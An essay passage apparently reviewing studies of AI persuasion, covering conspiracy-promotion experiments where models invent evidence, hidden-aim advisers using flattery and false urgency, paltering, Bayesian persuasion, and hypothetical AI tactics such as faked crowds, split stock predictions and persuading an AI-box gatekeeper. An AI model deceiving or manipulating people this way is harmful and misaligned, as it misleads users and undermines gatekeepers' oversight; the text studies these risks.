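How hard people resist persuasion may depend on what they think they are dealing with. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the voter experiments, states that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. But the researchers report that they told the American participants beforehand that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and revealed its instructions only afterwards. So the American results come from people who knew they were talking with an AI but had been given a reason to trust it.

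Even without such reassurance, people seem to be less guarded with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking with an AI and others that they were talking with a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial opinion. People who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

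The reason seems to be that people see little point in arguing with something that won't change its mind. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many thought it had no real opinions or only fixed ones. When we disagree with a friend, we often defend our view partly in the hope of winning them over. Without that hope, people apparently listen to the other side's case without rehearsing their own. They might argue harder about abortion or immigration than about when to exercise, because more is at stake.

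This complicates the idea that knowing the speaker is an AI makes a person safer. A gatekeeper who tires of arguing can stop and keep saying no, but for someone chatting about exercise, no longer arguing may be the first step towards agreeing.

Tomaino's finding suggests another possible reason why the slowed AI lost its lead. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants who was writing to them, but a 300-word reply that arrives in under a second is a strong clue that the writer is an AI. People rated the slowed AI as 7.5 points more human-like, so they may have argued with it more. This could explain part of the AI's lead, but it can't easily explain the whole pattern, because the number of claims also predicted which groups of humans were more persuasive, and they all typed at human speed.

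AI persuades some people more easily than others. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) reports larger changes of opinion among people who trusted AI more, were more agreeable and extraverted, and enjoyed thinking hard. The last result makes more sense if AI persuades by supplying information than if it works mainly on careless people. Lin and colleagues also found larger effects in Canada among people who trusted AI. But the "only" in the first paper's title probably goes too far. In the 2026 experiments, the AI had a clear lead over human persuaders in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, though its lead was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue.

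### How far the results reach, and how long they last

Nearly all of these participants were paid volunteers in online studies. In the 2025 experiments they could leave after two turns without losing their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, so the conversations must have interested them somewhat. People who would never sign up to discuss politics with a stranger might react differently, or not reply at all. An eight-week experiment that tested AI persuasion outside a survey setting had little effect on political views.

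The contest with human experts, including world champions, was also narrow. Debaters and canvassers normally speak, but here they had to type, and they couldn't paste in prepared text or start writing before the other person had finished. They were also strangers to the people they talked with. A doctor, a sister or a trusted colleague might do much better, and so might an experienced negotiator or politician. The topics were mostly policies and candidates, on which new facts are useful, so the results don't show that 37 factual claims would persuade someone to forgive a parent or leave a religion.

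Most of the ratings came within minutes of the conversation. The few follow-ups show that the effect shrinks but partly lasts. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect still present after a month. In the United States, Lin and colleagues estimated that about a third remained after more than a month, but they measured this indirectly, by checking whether the people who had moved most during the conversation were still the furthest from their original position. When they compared the two groups' preferences directly, the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

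In the 2026 experiments, about 14% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, about 5% of its original size and no longer detectable. The AI's persuasion therefore didn't wear off sooner than the humans', although Hackenburg and colleagues had thought its rapid style might make it shallower. About four and a half months after the conversation, the researchers gave people another £1 and again asked how much they would like to donate. Those who had talked with the AI or a canvasser didn't give detectably more than the control group.

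## False claims and selected truths

If an AI persuades people mainly by making many factual claims, it matters whether those claims have to be true. A true conclusion has more real evidence to support it, and listeners may notice when a claim sounds made up. But someone arguing for a false conclusion can invent the most convincing evidence, and few people can check a dozen claims during a chat.

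The early evidence was encouraging, but it covered only attempts to reduce false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with GPT-4 lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average. With other colleagues, they later studied theories that were still developing, in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026). But an AI that can persuade people to give up conspiracy theories might be just as good at persuading them to adopt new ones.

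### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned each to an AI that argued for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, the AI's instructions allowed it to invent evidence. An automated fact-checker rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false and only 2% as true, so arguing for a theory almost always meant arguing for something false.

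The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against, and the difference in size between the two changes could be due to chance. The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o and had similar results, with a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9. When instructed to promote the theory, the standard model tried to do so in 97% of conversations, so its safeguards rarely stopped it. Changes in belief were measured against people's own earlier answers. There was no control group, because in previous experiments of this kind people who chatted about something unrelated had hardly changed their beliefs.

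One participant in the second experiment wondered whether the government was spraying "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and put the chance at 49%. GPT-4o endorsed the idea and made up evidence for it. By the end of the conversation the participant was 99% sure and was writing about standing up to people in power.

Many people came to think a theory might be partly right, but large changes of mind were more common in the direction of the truth. The averages don't show this difference. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

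People's impressions of the AI gave them little protection. In the first two experiments, they thought the AI that promoted the theory gave stronger arguments and more new information. This may be partly because they had chosen theories they found somewhat believable, so the other AI had to contradict them. Across all four experiments combined, however, the AI that argued against the theory got slightly higher ratings, so the preference may not extend to newer models. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Political views made no reliable difference.

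Corrections worked well. After the AI had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it might have lied to them, and a second AI rebutted the false claims in the conversation. In the first experiment this lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving people 5.8 points more sceptical than when they started. The participant who had been 99% sure about chemtrails ended at 10%. But the correction came immediately, and the correcting AI had a full transcript of the conversation. Someone whose own chatbot misleads them may not find out for months, if ever, and by then may have forgotten which claims persuaded them.

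In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. When the AI had argued against the theory, the share of people willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to publish one opposing it rose by 22. Arguing for the theory had much less effect. With the two models that did best at this, the share willing to publish a supporting post rose by about 9 points, which could be chance. Perhaps people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they half believe in private. If so, an AI could spread a false belief to many people one at a time without many of them promoting it publicly. Nobody posted anything, though, so the experiment measured only what people said they would do.

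### A quiz with right and wrong answers

Conspiracy theories are an unusual kind of falsehood, often vague and hard to disprove. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested persuasion with quiz questions instead. Their 888 quiz takers each answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for right answers. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted during it with a persuader, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the assigned answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

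People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. When Claude argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 82.4%, and when it argued for the wrong one, accuracy fell to 55.1%. Human persuaders had smaller effects, raising accuracy to 78.0% and lowering it to 62.4%. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, people scored 75.3% alone, 83.6% when the AI argued for the right answer and 57.8% when it argued for the wrong one.

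Claude lowered people's accuracy by 15.1 points when misleading them and raised it by 12.2 points when helping them. These figures are hard to compare directly because people who already get 70% right have more room to do worse than to do better. Claude eliminated about 41% of the mistakes people would have made on their own, and made them miss about 22% of the questions they would have got right. By that measure it was clearly better at helping than at misleading, probably because many people already knew the answer and were hard to talk out of it. The difference would presumably be smaller on a subject they knew nothing about.

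Quiz takers also became warier. On the first question, they went along with Claude about 13 percentage points more often than with a human persuader, but this gap shrank by about a point with each question, mostly because of questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers who had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one then went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made no detectable difference.

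So people can learn to distrust an AI that misleads them, provided they know enough to catch it at least once. The quiz gave them many chances, because Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time. An AI that was right 99 times and misleading once would be much harder to catch, and the 99 accurate answers would give people a reason to believe the misleading one.

The researchers examined the wording of the chats to try to explain Claude's advantage. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human persuaders, and used more words of complete certainty, such as "totally" and "completely". People were more likely to go along with persuaders who used such words. This may explain a little of the advantage, but counting words is a crude measure of confidence. DeepSeek also used even more of these words than Claude and was less persuasive.

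### Telling the AI to be accurate

In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues tested a simple remedy by giving the standard GPT-4o the same task as before but telling it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for a conspiracy theory, the share of its supporting claims that were false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and its effect on belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. When it argued against a theory, it was about as persuasive as before, with an effect of 11.0 points.

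This instruction explicitly required accuracy, whereas the one that made models less accurate in the 19-model study only told them to concentrate on facts and evidence.

In about 15% of the conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory. Often it began by listing accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side, and in these conversations belief fell by 14.4 points. This explains only part of the drop in the average, because even when the model did argue for the theory, it was only 64% as persuasive as without the accuracy instruction. It still moved belief by more than 7 points towards conclusions that were nearly always false.

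The fourth experiment tested newer models. The researchers again allowed them to invent evidence, so any restraint had to come from the models' training.

| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory when told to | False claims when told to argue for the theory | Change in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
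| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually ignored its instructions and argued against the theory, so people left the conversation believing the theory less. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-4o, had almost always complied, so companies can evidently train a model to resist this kind of request. The other three companies had not done this, or had not done it effectively.

Of the three models that complied, Claude raised belief the most, even though its claims were false about half as often as Grok's or Gemini's. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result fits the earlier test in which inventing information did not make a model more persuasive. It also suggests that much of the persuasion would remain even if false claims were caught.

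### How to mislead without lying

Suppose an AI working for the campaign to close Maria's street tells her that collisions outside the school doubled last year, that police caught a driver doing twice the speed limit there in March, and that the street has no crossing. A fact-checker would find no errors in what it told her, but the AI doesn't mention that collisions went from one to two, that both of last year's involved parked cars, or that the speeding driver came through at three in the morning. Maria concludes that children are in danger on their way to school.

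Paltering means deliberately deceiving people with true statements. Costello and colleagues think GPT-4o did this when they required it to be accurate. It could pick out suggestive facts, leave out context, or place two true claims side by side so that they seemed to imply a third. To see how much depended on false claims, they looked at the most accurate quarter of the conversations in which the AI argued for a theory. In the first two experiments, these conversations raised belief by about 11 points, nearly as much as the average. With the accuracy instruction, they raised it by about 5.

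Maria can defend herself by asking questions. If she asks whether anyone was hurt, an AI that may only make accurate statements has to say no, change the subject or admit that it doesn't know. But she has to think of the question first, and a well-chosen set of facts can make it seem unnecessary.

If she knows that the AI works for the campaign, she can also assume that it has left out whatever doesn't help its side, and discount what it tells her. But economists have shown that even a listener who does this perfectly can be exploited.

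### The prosecutor and the judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor must report the results of an investigation fully and truthfully, but can design it, for example by choosing which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to call.

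If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge knows only that 30% of defendants are guilty and acquits everyone. If the prosecutor runs a perfect investigation, the judge convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that always flags guilty defendants but also flags innocent ones three times in seven. Out of 100 defendants, the results are as follows.

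| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The 30 innocent defendants in the first column are three-sevenths of 70. When the judge sees a flag, she knows that it might be one of these false alarms, and she works out the probability of guilt with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

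P(guilty | flagged) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

That is just enough to convict. (At exactly 50% she doesn't mind either way, and in the model she then does what the prosecutor wants. A real prosecutor could flag very slightly fewer innocent people to be safe.) A cleared defendant is certainly innocent, so she acquits. Without being lied to or making any error of reasoning, she therefore convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

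Three in seven is the largest fraction of innocent defendants that the investigation can flag with the judge still convicting everyone flagged. If it flagged four in seven, it would produce 40 false alarms and 30 correct flags. A flagged defendant would then have a 43% chance of being guilty, and the judge would acquit everyone. If it flagged two in seven, that chance would be 60%, which is more than the judge needs to convict, and she would convict only 50 people.

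The trick works because correct reasoning fixes only the average of the judge's beliefs, which has to stay at 30% across all 100 defendants. The prosecutor can choose how to spread that average. Making the judge certain that 40 defendants are innocent loses the prosecutor no convictions, because the judge would have acquitted them anyway. The judge's belief that each of the other 60 is guilty then rises to 50%, which is just enough to change the verdict.

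Only the prosecutor, who designed the investigation, benefits from the new information; the judge is right no more often than before. Without an investigation, she acquits everyone and is right in 70 cases out of 100. With the prosecutor's investigation, she is right about the 40 cleared defendants and the 30 guilty ones, which is again 70.

### What the judge has to know

The result depends on strong assumptions. The judge knows the share of guilty defendants and exactly how the investigation works, including how often it flags innocent people. The prosecutor has to commit to the method in advance and can't change a result afterwards. In *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024), the ability to commit is valuable to the prosecutor, even though it sounds like a restriction. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2015) shows why. If the prosecutor claimed guilt every time, a judge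 who knew this would ignore the claim and acquit everyone based on what she already believed.

Some real situations come close to these conditions. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of drug trials, where companies have to register the design before they recruit patients. A conversation with a chatbot doesn't come close, because Maria can't see the AI's instructions, doesn't know which facts it considered and left out, and has no record of how often it has misled other people.

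That makes her position worse than the judge's. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that their prosecutor does at least as well as one who faces the same judge under other rules of communication, including rules that allow lying. So 60% is the highest conviction rate any of these prosecutors can reach, but only if the judge understands where the information comes from. Kamenica (2019) explains in a later review that the theory is about listeners of this kind. A judge who took every flag as proof of guilt would convict anyone the prosecutor flagged, up to all 100.

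So telling people how an AI selects its facts would help, because it would put them in the position of the well-informed judge instead of the trusting one. It would not make them safe, because even the well-informed judge convicts 30 innocent people. To do better, she would need evidence the prosecutor did not control, such as a test she ordered herself.

### An adviser with a hidden incentive

A more everyday version of the problem is a financial adviser who earns a commission on only some investments. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested something similar with AI in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. In their study, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain chose a practical question about money, work, health, privacy or relationships to ask an AI adviser, GPT-4o. Participants knew that the adviser was an AI but not that it might have an aim of its own.

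Some advisers had a harmful hidden aim, such as getting the person to spend more on sponsored products, share unnecessary private details or rely on the AI instead of friends. Others had a helpful hidden aim, such as pointing out cheaper options or encouraging rest. A third group was told to give balanced advice. Half of the advisers in each group received a profile of the person's background, personality and values and had to tailor their advice to it. Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement related to the aim. The table shows the average change, where positive numbers mean movement toward the hidden aim.

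| Adviser's aim | With a personal profile | Without a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, hidden | +10.4 | +9.7 |
| Helpful, hidden | −0.4 | −2.8 |
| None (balanced advice) | −0.5 | +3.5 |

The harmful advisers moved people by about 10 points, and the profile made no detectable difference, which matches the small effect of personalisation in the political experiments. The helpful advisers had no measurable effect. Shen and colleagues conclude that manipulation is most dangerous when it serves harmful ends, but their explanation for the gap is that most people probably already agreed that rest and privacy are good for them, which left little room to persuade them further. An adviser with a helpful aim that people initially disliked, such as giving up alcohol, might have had much more effect.

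It's also unclear how the harmful advisers did it. At each turn, their instructions offered three tactics from a list that included guilt, flattery, false urgency and appeals to authority, and they could use one or none. The researchers didn't separate the effect of these tactics from the effect of false claims or selected truths. A smaller study with 115 people and Gemini 2.5 Flash found changes of about the same size, but that figure combines the results for advisers with and without a hidden aim, so it's weak evidence about whether the harmful ones would be as effective with another model.

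Shen and colleagues then tested whether AI models could tell how far a conversation had moved someone. They gave four models the transcript, the statement and the person's first rating, and asked them to predict the second. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes was between 0.38 and 0.46, which the researchers call moderate. The best model, GPT-4o, was wrong by 14.3 points on average. Guessing that nobody had changed their mind would have given an average error of 15.7 points, the average size of the actual changes. The other three models were about as accurate as that guess. Giving the models the person's demographics and personality scores didn't reliably help, though newer models might do better.

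Existing methods of detecting manipulation did no better, because the amount of manipulation they found in a conversation had little relation to how far the person's belief moved. A single plausible remark about what most people buy may change someone's mind when a conversation full of flattery would not.

### What a rule of accuracy would prevent

If every factual claim an AI made had to be true, the conversation about chemtrails could not have happened as it did, and Grok and Gemini could not have said most of what they said in favour of conspiracy theories. The rule would be most effective where a single fact settles the matter, as in the quiz, because it is hard to argue for the wrong capital of Australia using only true statements. It would barely weaken honest persuasion, since GPT-4o argued against conspiracy theories about as well with the rule as without it.

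The rule would help much less in the case of Maria's street, because the AI that told her about the doubled collisions obeyed it. The prosecutor obeyed it too. The rule would also miss many of the tactics available to the hidden advisers. Telling someone that they clearly make smart decisions is flattery, which no fact-checker can rate true or false. The same is true of an appeal to values. If an AI tells Maria every week that nothing matters more than a child's safety, it hasn't made a factual error, whatever it leaves out.

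A stricter rule would require both the individual claims and the overall impression to be accurate. GPT-5.2's behaviour suggests that a model can follow something like this rule, at least for conspiracy theories, where the evidence mostly points one way. The rule would be much harder to apply to a dispute over closing a street. The campaign would say the important fact is the missing crossing, the drivers would say it's the absence of injuries, and whoever trained the AI would have to decide which fact Maria needs to hear. She still might not know who was paying for the advice.

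## Spectacle, theatre and ritual

So far, the AIs have only written to people, usually one at a time. Humans who want to change minds have seldom limited themselves to that. Lan, Mohr and colleagues (2018), in *Fake science*, mention ancient Egyptian priests who used conjuring tricks to make it look as if they were talking with gods, and Victorian spiritualists whose séances fed a belief in spirits. A spectacle is a staged event or production, such as a film, a ritual or a stunt, that works on an audience through more than argument. The long history of spectacle suggests an argument about AI:

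1. Staged events have long shaped what people believe.
2. People already know how to stage them, so using them needs no new discovery about the mind.
3. An AI that can make media, direct people or run many accounts could use the same methods.
4. Therefore, a test in which an AI only exchanges text understates its influence.

The first premise is true, but historical examples make it look stronger than it is, because people remember the séances that made converts and forget the ones that bored everybody. They also rarely know what the audience believed beforehand.

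There is good evidence for the second. *Society of the Psyop, Part 2* (Paglen, 2024) recounts how the CIA hired the stage magician John Mulholland in 1953, and how he wrote its field officers a manual of deception, in print since 2009. But knowing the methods doesn't guarantee a good show. *Magic Performances* (Lesaffre, Kuhn and colleagues, 2018) describes three fake psychic demonstrations. In the first, a professional magician did 20 minutes of tricks with cards, keys and locks, and the students said afterwards that they weren't very impressed. The researchers then brought in another magician, who pretended to contact a dead relative, and agreement that the show was psychic rose by about 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. Performers find out what works by trying it on audiences, and an AI would have to do the same, though it could probably try more versions at less cost.

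Whether the third premise and the conclusion hold depends on how the spectacle affects its audience, because some effects take much more than words to produce.

### Absorption in a story

People following a story mostly want to know what happens next, so they may raise fewer objections than they would to an argument. The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock called absorption in a story "transportation". In 2000 they reported experiments with a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a little girl at a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the more they agreed with what the story implied, for instance that psychiatric patients need closer supervision, and the fewer passages they marked as ringing false. Whether the researchers called the story fact or fiction made little difference.

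These results fit the idea that absorbed readers argue back less. However, Green and Brock mostly measured how absorbed people were instead of controlling it, so readers' existing beliefs may partly explain their absorption. For example, a reader who already thinks psychiatric patients are dangerous may get absorbed more easily in a story that portrays them that way.

People pick up false beliefs from fiction even when they know it is fiction. This weakens a common objection to worries about spectacle, that cinema audiences know they are watching a film. That knowledge stops them from running from a train on the screen, however realistic the picture, but it doesn't stop them from getting a wrong idea of how trains work. Kuhn, Ortega and colleagues (2022), in *Experiencing misinformation*, review experiments in which people read stories containing factual errors and later repeated them in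 a quiz, even errors that contradicted common knowledge. Warning readers that authors take liberties with facts didn't prevent this, and some errors stuck even when the researchers had pointed them out. Such errors are hard to avoid because much of what fiction shows about the world is true. Many foreigners know from American films that Americans eat turkey at Thanksgiving, and nothing in a film marks which of its other details the writer made up.

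Whether stories persuade better than facts is less clear. *Examining the Persuasive Effects of Health Communication in Short Videos*, a review, found mixed results for storytelling. In one experiment it covers, a narrative video about influenza changed people's sense of the threat more than an informational one did, but not their intentions or behaviour. In the British experiments, human persuaders who relied on stories, questions and shared values also did no better than those who relied on facts, although a few typed lines can hardly absorb a reader as a novel does.

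In the AI-box experiment, an AI has almost everything it needs to influence someone with a story. It can tell the story in text, and the gatekeeper has promised two hours of attention. It lacks only a willing reader. Most people choose a novel or a series because they want to be absorbed, but the gatekeeper is looking for the trick from the first sentence.

### A demonstration that passes for evidence

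Psychologists in London and Lausanne have spent years staging fake psychic demonstrations for students. In the version that Kuhn and colleagues used, a magician called Cyril asks volunteers to choose a colour on a die and names it correctly four times out of five. The die secretly transmits the answer, and he gets one wrong on purpose to seem more genuine. He then calls up an accomplice posing as a random audience member and claims to sense her dead father. He gives the father's name as Zack, when it is supposedly Jack. She acts upset as he adds more details, and he finishes by telling her that her father is proud of her.

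Before the show, the researchers split the students into three groups. One just waited, one read that Cyril was a magician with no psychic powers, and one read that plus an explanation of how he would do the tricks, including the accomplice's role. Belief in psychic powers rose by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale in the group that just waited, and by about half as much in the group told only that he was a magician. The paper's abstract presents the second rise as an increase despite the warning, but it fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The group that knew how the tricks worked showed no detectable change.

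The experimenter had also given everyone a reason to doubt the warning, by saying that the university's own researchers had tested Cyril and that he had done better than chance. Some students may have believed the experimenter over a line in a booklet, which is different from believing in something they knew to be fake.

Other studies differ on how much a label helps. *Priming psychic and conjuring abilities of a magic demonstration influences event interpretation* (Mohr, Koutrakis and Kuhn, 2015) found that students who read that the performer was a conjuror were more likely to explain the show as conjuring. Lesaffre and colleagues found no such difference among 261 students in the London shows of 2018. Of these, 96 agreed both that the performer had used psychic powers and that he had used ordinary tricks.

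The largest study, *Talking to the dead in the classroom* (Lesaffre, Kuhn and colleagues, 2020), involved 419 Swiss students and left the performer's identity open. The die broke down on the day, so the show consisted almost entirely of the act about the dead father. About 65% of the students favoured a psychic explanation when rating possible explanations, but when they described the show in their own words, only 120 of 385 clearly called it psychic and 167 expressed doubts. The rating scales apparently made people look more convinced than they were.

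Even a convincing show had limited effects on wider beliefs. In Switzerland, belief in contact with spirits increased, but belief in the paranormal as a whole did not. The London shows of 2018 changed neither religious nor other paranormal beliefs.

People may be easier to mislead with something that sounds scientific. Lan and colleagues had a performer tell 90 Chinese students that he could read tiny facial expressions and muscle movements. He then used a concealed device to find a hidden coin four times out of four. Afterwards, the students believed more strongly that such skills could reveal people's thoughts in other situations. It made no difference whether they had read that he belonged to a magic association or a psychology association. The study had no group that answered the questions twice without seeing the trick, so some of the rise may have come from repetition.

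Why would an explanation of the trick help so much more than the word "magician"? Kuhn and colleagues suggest that the bare label leaves too much unexplained. Suppose a student thinks there is a 5% chance that Cyril is psychic, and that a real psychic would certainly get these details right. She knows it could be a trick but can't see how, so she guesses that a magician would manage it only one time in five. By the same rule the judge used for flagged defendants, her belief after the show should be

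P(psychic | correct details) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.21

If she knows about the accomplice, she expects a magician to succeed every time, so her belief stays at 5%. Her reasoning is sound in both cases, but when she doesn't know about the accomplice, she underestimates what a magician can do because she can't imagine the method. A gatekeeper underestimates an AI for the same reason.

In a second experiment, Kuhn and colleagues explained the tricks after the show instead. Belief in psychic powers fell straight away and remained lower a week later among the 78 of the 125 students who answered again. But explanations don't convince everyone. According to Paglen, Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, tried to dispel the illusion by publishing exactly how it worked, and was horrified that some users still thought it was sentient.

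A fake video is the most obvious way for an AI to stage a demonstration, but there are others. Suppose it messages 6,400 people about a company's shares, telling half that the price will rise this week and half that it will fall. Each week after that, it writes only to the people who have received correct predictions, and again splits them in half. After six weeks, 100 people have seen six correct predictions, and none of them knows about the other 6,300. Each has seen a record that guessing would produce only 1 time in 64, but the AI needed no knowledge of shares to create it. With a single gatekeeper, the AI would have to guess correctly all six times, and would fail 63 times out of 64.

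### The AI as its own accomplice

Cyril's show depended on the young woman who cried. An AI can supply an accomplice by opening a second account, and one experiment tested something similar. In Sasaki and Inaba's *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), 480 Japanese participants chatted with an AI that argued for healthier eating. For three-quarters of them, a second AI called Yuu joined as a fellow listener. Yuu began by raising doubts. In two groups it agreed in the third turn, and in another it never did. Some participants had a friendly chat with Yuu beforehand.

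The abstract reports that seeing Yuu persuaded made people change their attitudes more, which is true compared with seeing Yuu hold out. Among people who had chatted with Yuu first, that difference was 0.63 points on a five-point scale. Adding a persuaded Yuu made no statistically significant difference compared with an AI that argued alone. The clearest effect of a companion was to reduce attitude change, as people who saw Yuu hold out changed 0.36 points less than people who had no companion.

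So this accomplice did little to persuade people, while a visible sceptic protected them. Yuu's name in the chat identified it as a dialogue agent, and participants had just practised rating whether such an agent had been persuaded, so few can have mistaken it for an ordinary bystander. An accomplice that passed as human might be more persuasive. The young woman in the lecture theatre also played a different role from Yuu, because she confirmed facts that only she could know rather than saying that she agreed with Cyril.

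### What a drama shows about other people

Radio helped bring about the Rwandan genocide of 1994. The station RTLM had broadcast more and more anti-Tutsi jokes and commentary, and an international tribunal later convicted its founders of crimes of genocide. Ten years after the killings, the organisation LaBenevolencija tried to use radio for the opposite purpose, with a soap opera called *New Dawn*. In the story, two neighbouring communities fall out over scarce land and government favours, and one attacks the other. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth movement for peace. The script never mentions Hutus or Tutsis, because the censors wouldn't have allowed it.

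*Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (Paluck, 2009) reports a year-long field experiment that compared Rwandans who listened to *New Dawn* with others who listened to a soap opera about health. The writers of *New Dawn* tried to teach people where prejudice and violence come from by having wise characters explain it, but this did little to change what listeners personally believed. Listeners did change their view of what other Rwandans do, or ought to do, about matters such as marriage between groups, trust and speaking out against leaders. They also disagreed more openly and cooperated more.

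Maria's neighbours might react to a drama in the same way. Suppose one of them privately favours closing the street but assumes everyone else would think him a crank. A local radio play in which ordinary parents argue for the closure wouldn't change his opinion, but it might change what he says at the school gate. If researchers asked him to rate the closure from 0 to 100 before and after the play, they would record no effect. Most experiments on AI persuasion ask that kind of question, so they could miss this influence even if it were large.

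The experiment doesn't show that drama works better than a leaflet or a lecture, because the control group heard a drama as well. Rwandans also usually listen to the radio in groups. Paluck found signs that discussion and emotion played a part but didn't vary either, so the conversations may have mattered as much as the programme. The setting was also unusual, because talking openly about ethnicity was practically forbidden and many listeners may have had little idea what their neighbours thought. People might learn less about each other's views from a drama in a country where they argue openly online.

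To use this mechanism, an AI would need a listener who cares what a community accepts, and a way to show the listener that community. It could write the play or run accounts that pose as neighbours. In the AI-box setting, it could tell the gatekeeper what other gatekeepers think, but the gatekeeper would have no other evidence for the claim.

### An event that everyone knows everyone saw

Some actions make sense only if enough other people join in. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe argued that public ceremonies help people act together by creating common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on.

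Suppose 100 parents, including Maria, are each willing to stand in the road outside the school on Monday morning to demand the closure, but only if they expect at least 60 others to join them. With fewer, the drivers would just shout at them. An AI talks privately with every parent and persuades all 100 that the protest is a good idea. Measured by attitude change, it has succeeded completely, but nobody turns up on Monday, because each parent knows only about her own conversation and has no reason to expect the others to come.

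The AI could add that the other 99 parents agree. Maria now believes that they all support the protest, but each of them will also come only if they expect 60 others to, and as far as she knows, nobody has told them what she has just heard. She expects them to stay at home, so she does too. If the AI then tells everyone that it has told everyone, each parent can still doubt whether the others know that everyone was told. Logically, no finite number of such messages removes this kind of doubt. Real people probably stop reasoning after two or three steps, so telling them "I have sent this to all of you" might be enough if they believed it.

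Now suppose the head teacher announces the plan in the school hall. Every parent there sees the other parents hear it, and sees that the others have noticed them hearing it too.

| How the parents hear of the plan | Others each can expect | Parents who come |
|---|---|---|
| A private chat with each of the 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A private chat that adds "everyone agrees" | 0 | 0 |
| An announcement to 60 parents in the hall | 59 | 0 |
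| An announcement to 61 parents in the hall | 60 | 61 |
| An announcement to all 100 in the hall | 99 | 100 |

The outcomes in the last two rows are possible but not certain. If all 100 parents leave the hall expecting the others to lose their nerve, they all stay at home, as each expected the others to. Small doubts matter a lot near the threshold. If Maria thinks that each of the other 99 parents is 70% likely to come, she expects about 69 of them and goes. At 60% she expects about 59 and doesn't. A show of hands or a song would give her a reason to raise her estimate, and this may be part of the purpose of rituals.

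Chwe applied the same idea to advertising. Someone who sees an advert during the Super Bowl, the American football final, knows that tens of millions of others are seeing it too. This helps sell products that people want only if others will buy them, such as a new type of computer.

A chatbot that talks to everyone separately is badly suited to creating common knowledge. The more it tailors its words to each person, the less anyone can assume that others have heard the same thing. An AI that ran many accounts could overcome this by faking a crowd. Suppose a web page shows 61 pledges to join the protest, 40 of them from accounts the AI controls. If all 100 parents see the page and trust it, each can expect at least 60 others, and all 100 may turn up although only 21 of them had pledged. Once they have turned up, nobody has much reason to check the list. But if someone exposes the fake accounts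 on Sunday evening, the parents have only the 21 genuine pledges to go on, and they stay at home.

This changes only what the parents expect one another to do, not what they think about the street. The example also gives every parent the same threshold. In a real school, a few would probably protest alone and some would join a group of five, so private persuasion could start a chain of people joining. The AI-box setting rules out this mechanism, because common knowledge needs at least two people who can observe each other, and the gatekeeper is alone.

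### Video against text

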